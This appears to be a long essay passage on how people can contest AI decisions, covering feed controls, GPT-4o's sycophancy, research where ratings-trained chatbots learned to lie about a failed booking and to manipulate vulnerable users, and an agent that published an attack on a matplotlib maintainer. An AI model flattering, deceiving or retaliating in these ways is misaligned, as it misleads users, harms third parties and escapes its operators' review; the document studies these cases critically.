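Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Someone who rejected cooking videos during a busy week and now watches them has probably changed her mind. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video because it is in front of him, and TikTok may then treat a lapse as a new preference. The platform could ask him before bringing the topic back. These figures may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes.

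Platforms have since begun to let people state their preferences more directly. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes a tool that lists the topics shaping a user's recommendations and lets her ask for more or less of each. The tool has covered the whole app since June 2026. Threads, which Meta also owns, has tested requests in ordinary language that begin "Dear Algo". Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026) reports that these requests are temporary and that other people can see them if the user's profile is public. A woman who wants fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage might not want others to see that request.

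Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that under the older recommendations "the conversation with the system became one-sided", as quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. The article predicts that few people will use the new tool, Your Algorithm, and there appears to be no independent test of it yet. People can't use it to request fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, or more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Meta does offer a separate chronological feed of followed accounts. It is also giving American teenagers a way to opt out of recommendations from December 2026, but this came from a legal settlement, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*.

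### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

A recommender mostly uses a person's feedback to change her own feed, whereas a developer that trains a chatbot on ratings changes the answers everyone gets.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. Suppose Dorota asks a chatbot whether to borrow money for a second van. The chatbot could frankly warn her that January is a slow month for upholsterers, or flatter her by congratulating her on her ambition. The developer's main signal, for accuracy and usefulness, scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, which predicts whether users will press thumbs-up, scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

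If the main signal makes up 80 per cent of the score, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering answer 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores 0.70 and the frank answer 0.60. The developer has changed the result only by giving the thumbs ratings more weight. It has not told the model to flatter anyone, and the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

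OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The episode therefore doesn't show that ratings alone were to blame.

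OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured the kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

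Feedback did help after the release. OpenAI staff watched early usage and users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI promised to let problems of this kind block future releases, even when the ratings look good.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret following bad advice. It may help less when someone has grown attached to a flattering chatbot, because she might stay satisfied for years.

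### What a model can learn from ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated training on user ratings changes a model's behavior. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

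In one test, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking. In a therapy-like test, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage those plans.

Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2 per cent of users doing so. Background details about each user suggested who was easily led and who was independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else sound advice. A developer who read 100 conversations at random would find about two with vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal this difference in treatment either.

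The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

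The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often commercial chatbots have learned it.

Studies with real people support parts of the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn "love" reactions, and users gave it 28 per cent more of them in a live test. The team also encountered reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing its job better, and had to balance the reactions against other goals. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel, yet people rated those answers higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. Neither study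 tested whether a chatbot would single out a vulnerable minority.

### Who presses the button

Even honest ratings can mislead a developer, because the people who give them differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and 70 per cent satisfy the user. If 2 per cent of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 0.5 per cent of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 14,000 positive ratings and 1,500 negative ones. About 90 per cent of its ratings are then positive.

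| Situation | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 70% | 2% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Less useful chatbot | 60% | 2% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Less useful chatbot that flatters people | 60% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Original chatbot, but unhappy users rate more | 70% | 0.5% | 2% | 37% |

When satisfaction falls by ten points, the share of positive ratings falls by less than five. If the less useful chatbot also flatters people, so that more of its satisfied users rate it, its ratings improve even though 100,000 more conversations a month leave people dissatisfied. If dissatisfied users were more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the original chatbot would look like a failure.

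The developer could correct for this if it knew how often each group presses the button. To find out, it could pick conversations at random and ask those users whether the answer helped. Some would ignore the question, but the developer would know how many and could check whether they used the chatbot differently from those who replied.

A random sample would not help with the user whose trip the chatbot falsely reported booking, because she is satisfied until she reaches the airport. To catch the error, the developer would have to compare what the chatbot told her with what its booking tool did. A random sample would also miss people who never use the chatbot but are affected by it, such as a tenant whose landlord used it to write an eviction notice.

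### Giving way and listening

A person who corrects a chatbot can give reasons, which she cannot do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Suppose the lender's chatbot brings up the false debt in Dorota's file, and she replies that she has repaid it. The chatbot apologises and says she is right. If it would say the same to someone who still owed the money, it has not evaluated her objection. It has not changed her file either, so the model will still score her at 588.

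To tell whether a chatbot responds to the merits of an objection, researchers have to measure how often it corrects a wrong answer after a sound objection and how often it abandons a right answer after a baseless one. A chatbot that changes its answer 90 per cent of the time in both cases is giving way to pressure, while one that does so 5 per cent of the time in both cases is resisting almost all objections. If the figures are 85 and 10 per cent, the quality of the objection makes a difference.

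In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged answers to mathematical and medical questions from versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.5 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent. The researchers call both kinds sycophancy, but a model that accepts a correct answer when someone supplies it may simply be learning from the correction. The changes from right to wrong are more troubling. They were most common when the challenge included citations, so the appearance of authority seems to have influenced the models.

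Models can also resist good corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a problem, then gave them targeted feedback from another model that had nearly complete access to the correct answer. The models often failed to incorporate all of the feedback, even over repeated attempts. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that models were less willing to change their answer when they could see their first answer. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

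These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Training a chatbot only to resist pressure could make it worse at accepting valid corrections, so its developer needs to report how often it does each.

Good judgment alone won't let the chatbot resolve Dorota's dispute, because her receipt is the evidence and the lender holds the file. The chatbot should ask for the receipt, tell her it can't confirm the payment, and pass the dispute to someone who can correct the record. If it can't pass the dispute on, it should direct her to the appeal form instead of agreeing with her.

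### What a rating cannot express

Dorota might also press thumbs-down on the lender's online explanation of her refusal. She may mean that the explanation was confusing, that the debt is false, that the model is unfair to self-employed people, or that no lender should use a score at all. The lender receives the same signal whichever she means. If it uses these ratings to train the system that writes its explanations, applicants will like the explanations better, but the lender will still refuse the same people.

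A rating applies to one answer, so people can't use it to object to the rule behind the answer or the decision to use AI. Some people object in other ways. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback on recommended content, describes participants who turned off personalisation to express overall dissatisfaction. They eventually turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant, and the platform could easily have read this as approval. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users persuaded it to bring the model back by protesting publicly.

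A richer form could keep the single click and then offer a few optional questions:

- Are you objecting to this answer, to how the system works, or to our using it for this purpose?
- What is wrong, and do you have evidence?
- What would you like us to change?
- Does the problem affect other people?
- Would you like a reply, and how much of the conversation may we keep?

The deployer should then let the objector know who received the objection and what that person decided. A small study suggests that such feedback matters more than the number of controls. For *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool for shaping feeds on the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare a simple version with richer ones. The richer versions did not necessarily feel like more work. People's experiences depended more on whether they could check what their choices had done and fix the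 result.

Few people would fill in the form, but a deployer may not need many. If one in ten of the 1,500 people who pressed thumbs-down answered the questions, staff would have 150 replies to read each month. Suppose 60 complain that answers are too long, and nine say that the chatbot should not advise people on medication at all. A deployer that ranks complaints by number will shorten the answers first. It could instead decide in advance to send any objection to a use, even from one person, to someone with the authority to stop that use.

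## Who answers when the system is only a tool, and when it acts on its own?

A deployer has to decide who has the authority to handle an objection before it can send it to them. Dorota would achieve nothing by telling her lender's model that its score of 588 is unfair, because the model only turns a row of figures into a number. It can't consider a reason, promise to treat the next upholsterer differently or withdraw itself from use. Systems like this are non-agentic. They only return an output such as a score or a ranking, so objections have to go to a person or body with power over the system. Agentic systems, which pursue a task over many steps, can read and reply to an objection while they work, but they take their instructions from someone else.

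### What an addressee must be able to do

The lender could print a contact address on its refusal letter without anyone having to answer Dorota. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* sets out the model that Pi and colleagues borrow. In it, an actor, such as a minister or a public agency, has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist, which questions and judges it. Bovens includes possible consequences for the actor because an actor that risks nothing is only supplying information. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot order a remedy, but parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

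Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his model also suits a lender. Whoever receives Dorota's letter must be able to find out what the model did with her file, give the lender's reasons, and change the decision or get it changed. That person must also answer to somebody, such as an ombudsman, for ignoring her. A call-centre worker who can only read the score aloud doesn't meet this test. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from publishing information, so a lender that posts its model's error rates online still hasn't answered Dorota, though the rates may be useful.

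Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, ask whom a person can face once an institution has replaced its staff with software. They propose that every system have a representative who is responsible for changing the algorithm and must justify its decisions when someone appeals. Explaining a decision is not enough, because "We took your age into account" may explain a refusal that breaks discrimination law.

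They describe an appeal as a dialogue in which two sides take turns. Suppose the lender's representative begins by claiming, without giving a reason, that the lender should refuse the loan. Dorota disputes the claim, which amounts to asking why. The representative replies that Dorota owes £1,400 and, when she disputes that too, points to her credit file. Dorota then produces her receipt. If the receipt counts as stronger evidence than the file, the representative has to find another reason or lose the appeal.

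Software could keep track of such a dialogue, but someone still has to decide whether a receipt outweighs a credit file. The institution must also decide in advance which kinds of argument it will accept. If the lender accepts only factual corrections, Dorota can't argue that scoring people is wrong. Dignum and colleagues also allow people to contest the list of permitted arguments, so someone must have the power to change it. They present this as a research idea and report no trial.

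Finding the right person is hard because so many people contribute to a decision. A data scientist chose the training records, a manager set the cut-off at 600, and a clerk sent the letter. Bovens discusses four ways around this "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, hold its head responsible for everyone, hold any member responsible, or judge each person by what they did. He thinks the last is morally the best for punishment. But Dorota can't know who did what, so she needs to be able to address the organisation as a whole and leave it to sort out individual blame afterwards. This works less well when several companies are involved and each can blame another, or when a company blames the software.

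### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline until February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

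Moffatt had reached someone who could explain the mistake, but nobody who would correct it. The next step was a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which could order the airline to pay. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal remarked that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Pi and colleagues quote those words as the airline's own, but they are the tribunal's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument was broader, since it would also have excused the company for a mistake by a human clerk.

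The tribunal rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision does not bind courts, and its reasoning covers only people who lost money by reasonably relying on false information. It also did not require changes to the chatbot, because Moffatt had asked only for a refund. Still, it makes clear that people misled by a company's chatbot can take their complaint to the company.

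### Workday and its customers

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the company in 2023. He says that employers using its software turned down about 100 of his applications, and that its screening tools discriminated against him. Workday replied in a statement to ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that its customers keep full control, and that the technology considers only job qualifications.

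If Workday is right, Mobley should take his objection to the employers. But each employer would have only one or two rejections to explain, and could truthfully say that software it did not build had ranked him low. If the software disadvantages older applicants, the pattern may be visible only across many employers, and Workday is much better placed than any of them to look for it.

In 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally and decided that it was not an employment agency. She let him argue instead that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported the agent argument.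 In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants so that they could join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people.

Lin mostly ruled against Workday again on 22 June 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California law where the employer using its software would not be. She rejected this because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination when it performs hiring functions, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. She also let people outside California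 rely on California law, since they allege that Workday designed and ran the screening there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

Pi and colleagues go too far when they write that the court ultimately rejected Workday's claim to be only a vendor. Lin has decided that the plaintiffs may try to prove their allegations. As of July 2026, no court had found that the tools discriminate or that Workday is responsible for anyone's rejection.

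Applicants shouldn't need a lawsuit to learn which company to write to. An employer could accept every objection to its own decisions and forward those that only the developer can resolve. The developer could offer a contact for people who, like Mobley, suspect a pattern across employers. Employers would also need to secure the right to inspect how the software ranks people before they buy it, just as Idaho needed to secure access to its assessment tool. Without that right, they may be unable to answer the objections they receive.

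### Whose instructions an agent follows

Suppose 40 customers owe Dorota money, and she has an AI agent send them reminders and pass long-overdue accounts to a debt collector. One of them, Kofi Osei, replies that he paid her in cash. The agent can read his message, ask him for a receipt and stop chasing him, none of which a credit-scoring model could do. But it works for Dorota, and there is good reason for agents not to take orders from outsiders. Otherwise a fraudster could email one and have it send him £500.

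Developers have written rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives weight to instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information to consider. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users. Text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, has no authority by default.

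Under both documents, then, Osei's message is not an order. They differ more in how they expect the AI to treat him. Anthropic's tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, even the other side in a negotiation, and not to harm or deceive them on a client's behalf. OpenAI's rules for agents focus on what the people giving instructions have approved. The agent should stay within an agreed scope, minimize side effects, and seek approval before taking steps that would be hard to undo. Other parts of the Model Spec restrict harm to third parties, so Osei still has some protection.

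Neither document, in these versions, requires an agent to pass a stranger's objection to the person it works for, or to tell the stranger who that person is. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave, and neither binds someone who runs another developer's model.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the change was a response to a small task that the project had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change and explains why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts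 on his blog. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the volunteers' work. He had also written up this task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. It looked into Shambaugh's background, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping". The post also contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly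 where people had followed a link to its post rather than his.

For days, Shambaugh could complain only to the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate an agent from their own computer, and nothing in its accounts identified the person who had set it up. He publicly asked that person to come forward and prove ownership by posting a unique key through one of the agent's accounts.

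The operator did come forward, though still anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The agent switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. By this account, when the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually left it to handle the comment itself, replying "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

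Each OpenClaw agent has a file, SOUL.md, that describes its personality and that it can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

### How autonomous was it?

Shambaugh thinks it 75 per cent likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. His main evidence is a record of the account's activity on GitHub. He found that the account had operated day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could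 have written them by hand.

This shows that no one steered the agent throughout, but it is weaker evidence about the attack itself. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. Nobody can verify the operator's statement, in which the operator wrote "did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". 404 Media notes that people had recently been passing off their own activity as that of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

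If the agent acted without instructions, it is also unclear where its combative personality came from. Either the operator or the agent may have written lines such as "Don't stand down" in the file, and the operator did not know when that line was added.

Shambaugh argues that these distinctions matter little to the people attacked. He is right when it comes to answering an objection, because in every version he needed to reach the operator and couldn't. The distinctions matter more for prevention. A rule requiring the operator to approve any post about a named person would have stopped an attack that nobody had ordered, but not one that the operator wanted. To prevent that, the model would have had to refuse or the operator would have had to fear the consequences. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported an agent putting pressure on a software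 maintainer.

A comment posted from the agent's account wrongly claimed that an operator has less control over an agent than a boss has over an employee, because a boss can retrain or dismiss people while an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. The Canadian tribunal rejected a similar position. An operator can also take away an agent's access to a blog, require approval before it publishes, or switch it off. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive at about that time.

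### What an agent would need

Bovens's model applies mainly after the event, when an actor accounts for what it has done. An agent can cause harm within minutes, so people also need a way to object while it is working. The matplotlib case suggests six duties, some of which an agent can carry out only if its operator, its developer or the website it uses makes that possible.

| Duty | What happened in the matplotlib case | Who can make it work |
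|---|---|---|
| Disclose the operator | Nobody could find out who ran the agent | Websites that give agents accounts |
| Recognise an objection | The agent answered a rejection on grounds of policy as if it were prejudice | The model's developer |
| Pause where harm is possible | The attack apparently went online without anyone reviewing it | The operator and the makers of the agent software |
| Pass the objection on | The operator told the agent to respond by itself | The operator |
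| Never retaliate | The agent researched and attacked the person who had turned it down | The developer and the operator |
| Keep a record | GitHub showed the agent's public actions, but not its messages with the operator | The makers of the agent software |

Operators could disclose their identity without having their names published. Some, such as a researcher whom strangers have harassed before, have good reasons for privacy. GitHub could verify who runs an agent, keep the name confidential, forward complaints, and release the name to a court. Shambaugh would go further by making operators legally liable for what their agents do and requiring websites to enforce the identification rules. People who run open models on their own computers could still evade these rules by posing as human users.

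The ban on retaliation prevents an agent from publishing a blog post criticising a maintainer, though a human programmer is free to do so. The rule is stricter for agents because human critics use their own time and risk their own reputations, while an operator could have a hundred agents publish such posts overnight. An agent can still argue that its code is good, and an operator who wants to criticise the maintainer personally can do so under a name that lets people hold the operator responsible.

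Written instructions alone won't guarantee any of this, since the agent's personality file already included an instruction to behave decently. The agent software would be safer if it held back any post about a named person until the operator approved it, whatever that file contains.

Records help people find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, including mistakes by human decision makers. Because the Civil Resolution Tribunal set out every figure in its Air Canada decision, anyone can check its arithmetic. Moffatt's two tickets cost a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal wrote C$1,630.36. It also overstated the reduced price of the outbound flight by C$10. Together, the two errors made Moffatt's award C$20 too low.

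### Could anyone then halt any agent?

If agents have to pause for objections, people may object just to stop them. A customer who doesn't want to pay could dispute every reminder, and a rival upholsterer could flood Dorota's agent with complaints.

The duty to pause should therefore be narrow. Osei says he has paid, so the agent should wait to send his account to the debt collector until Dorota has checked, and carry on with the other 39 customers. It can treat a hundred identical complaints as one. Osei still can't give the agent orders. It pauses because Dorota, or the agent's developer, has told it in advance to do so when someone raises this kind of dispute, which is compatible with both companies' rules about whose instructions count.

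A rough calculation can help the agent decide when to pause. Suppose a two-day delay costs Dorota £5, while a wrongful referral to a debt collector would cost Osei £500. If the probability that he is right is above 1 per cent, going ahead has an expected cost to him of more than £5, so the agent should pause unless it is almost certain that he is wrong. Another polite reminder might waste £2 of his time, which is less than the cost of the delay even if he is right, so the agent could send it and still tell Dorota about the dispute. This calculation treats a loss to him as equivalent to a gain to her, which he might not accept. Some actions, such as publishing a personal attack, should be ruled out however much the operator would gain.

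Stopping is sometimes more dangerous than continuing. If an agent defending a hospital's computers blocks an intruder and the intruder objects, the agent should keep working and alert a member of staff.

The matplotlib maintainers did not need a calculation to justify refusing the agent, because they decide what goes into their project. The agent could reasonably have asked them to reconsider, but otherwise it should have left. People with authority over the place where an agent is working should be able to turn it away without proving that it would do harm.

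Someone also has to read the objections. If an operator runs 1,000 agents, and each receives one objection a day that takes five minutes to consider, considering them all takes about 83 hours a day, or roughly ten full-time staff. An operator that can't provide that many staff should run fewer agents, or give them tasks that affect fewer people.

### Contesting a machine's moral judgment

Some researchers want to build artificial moral agents, systems that make moral decisions themselves. Aijaz (2024) argues in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* that challenging these systems requires a separate framework, because people should be able to dispute a system's ethics as well as its accuracy. She proposes five grounds for a challenge, which she calls ethical, epistemological, explainable, empirical and evaluative.

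In one of Aijaz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module injures a pet turtle. The owner could object that the robot caused harm (ethical), that it mistook the turtle for a pest (epistemological), or that it cannot explain what it did (explainable). The objection would be empirical if the robot had the facts right and still produced a bad outcome, and evaluative if nobody could correct or override it. Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important of the five.

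She also considers the product's stage of development and how widely its effects spread, and writes the result as P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C, where P is the stage, E the grounds, S the spread and C the contestation. Objectors assign the values themselves, so the formula is more of a checklist for comparing how urgent cases are than a formal test.

Aijaz's main reason for letting humans override such a system is that ethics is highly subjective. That seems insufficient, because human moral judgment is subjective too. Her point that these systems are not legal persons and cannot be held accountable is a better reason, since a person who overrides the system can be questioned afterwards and face consequences. She also cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because nobody can stop it. But Bostrom's machine makes no moral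 judgments, so the example supports being able to interrupt any powerful agent, whether or not its designers call it moral.

Her rule that human judgment takes precedence also leaves open which human should prevail. MJ Rathbun's operator and the matplotlib maintainers wanted different things from the agent. Her framework helps people say what is wrong with a system's decision, but they still need to know who has to answer them. Calling the system a moral agent could make that harder to establish by encouraging companies to claim that their software is responsible for itself, as Air Canada was understood to have done.

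Aijaz acknowledges that people usually contest these systems only after release, and that in medicine and warfare there may be no time to do so. In another of her examples, a military drone mistakes a civilian's selfie stick for a weapon. The civilian cannot object in time, so any useful objection has to come before deployment and reach the people who decide whether to deploy the drone.

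## How do objections lead to a changed design, and who decides?

A reviewer at Dorota's lender can delete a false debt and approve her loan the same afternoon. If she objects to how the model treats uneven incomes, or to scoring people for loans at all, that reviewer can do nothing about it. Unless the lender has decided in advance who can act on such objections, they will end up in a file of closed appeals.

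### A procedure for revising the system

The lender first has to record every objection in one place, whether it arrives as an appeal, a complaint or a remark to a call centre. Each record should keep the objector's own words, because a clerk choosing from a menu may tick "wrong data" for any objection the menu doesn't cover. Staff then sort the objections by whether they target a result, a rule or a use, though one letter may target all three.

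Suppose the lender receives 600 objections in a year, of which 420 concern results, 150 concern rules and 30 concern the use of scoring. Staff also need to look for patterns. If 96 of the 150 people who object to a rule are self-employed, and the self-employed are only a fifth of refused applicants, their share of these objections is about three times their share of refusals. If 90 of the 420 people who object to results dispute debts that the same credit agency reported, the lender should check its other files from that agency.

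Someone with the power to grant what the objectors want must then decide. A reviewer can decide objections to a result. The head of credit should decide objections to the rule on uneven incomes, and the lender needs a contract that obliges the software company to change the model or explain why it can't. Objections to scoring itself should go to the board, because the managers who bought the model would otherwise be judging their own purchase. Each decision also needs a deadline, because an organisation could otherwise avoid defending a decision by never making one. The lender might allow two weeks for objections to a result, three months for a rule and six months for scoring itself.

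The decision-maker either changes the system or refuses and gives reasons that address the objection. If someone objects that lenders shouldn't score people, replying that the model is accurate doesn't address the objection. If the lender changes the rule, it has to test the change. Old records aren't enough, because they don't show whether the upholsterers it refused would have repaid. The lender could lend to 200 self-employed applicants who qualify under the new rule but not the old one. If 168 of them repay, the repayment rate is 84 per cent, above the 80 per cent the lender requires.

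The lender then reports back to Dorota and the other 149 people who objected to a rule, because people who hear nothing have little reason to object again. It also publishes how many objections of each kind it received and what it changed.

### What the UN's criteria add

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say companies should provide ways for people to raise grievances. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for judging these grievance mechanisms. The last applies only to mechanisms that companies run or help to run.

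| Criterion | What it requires | Does the procedure above meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it is for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | Partly, since the lender still judges its own model |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help if they face barriers | No, this depends on the channels that feed it |
| Predictable | Each stage has a known process and time frame | Yes, through named decision-makers and deadlines |
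| Equitable | People can get the information and advice they need to take part fairly | No |
| Transparent | Objectors hear about progress, and the public can see how well the mechanism works | Yes, if the lender reports back and publishes figures |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | No, the lender could follow every step and keep a discriminatory rule |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses grievances to prevent later ones | Yes, by looking for patterns |
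| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the people concerned and seeks agreement with them | No, unless it discusses the change with self-employed applicants |

According to the official commentary on the last criterion, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also settle it alone. It should seek a solution both sides agree to, and if they need a ruling, an independent third party should make it. Dorota's lender could let an ombudsman rule on its scoring rules as well as on individual refusals.

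The Guiding Principles do not bind companies and are not specifically about AI. Principle 31 has no test like the one in the lender's procedure. That test matters for a statistical model because a change that helps one group can harm another.

### How organisations respond in practice

Organisations rarely follow such a procedure when someone challenges them in public. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results, and added cases from two earlier studies and the press. They stopped when further cases no longer added to their categories. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. The researchers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source.

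The study groups the organisations' responses into six kinds. The last column of the table below shows which part of the lender's procedure would make each kind harder.

| Response | Example | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, not a product | A named decision-maker |
| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | A record of every objection |
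| Restricting who can object, or where | Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours it had cut must use up its own appeals before going to court | A decision-maker outside the organisation |
| Justifying the algorithm | Arkansas called its tool "much more objective" than human assessors | Reasons that address the objection |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Non-disclosure agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | Published reports |
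| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while it appealed against a fine | A deadline, and a test of the change |

Five factors helped determine the outcome of the disputes. Challengers did better when they could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, when they formed visible coalitions, and when the organisation had an affordable alternative. It also mattered whether anyone could enforce a decision, and whether challengers presented their case as an isolated mistake or as part of a pattern. One factor could not make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition achieved little against a company that no regulator could act against. Tracing the harm mattered most at the start, while enforcement mattered most after the challengers had won, as the plaintiffs in Idaho discovered.

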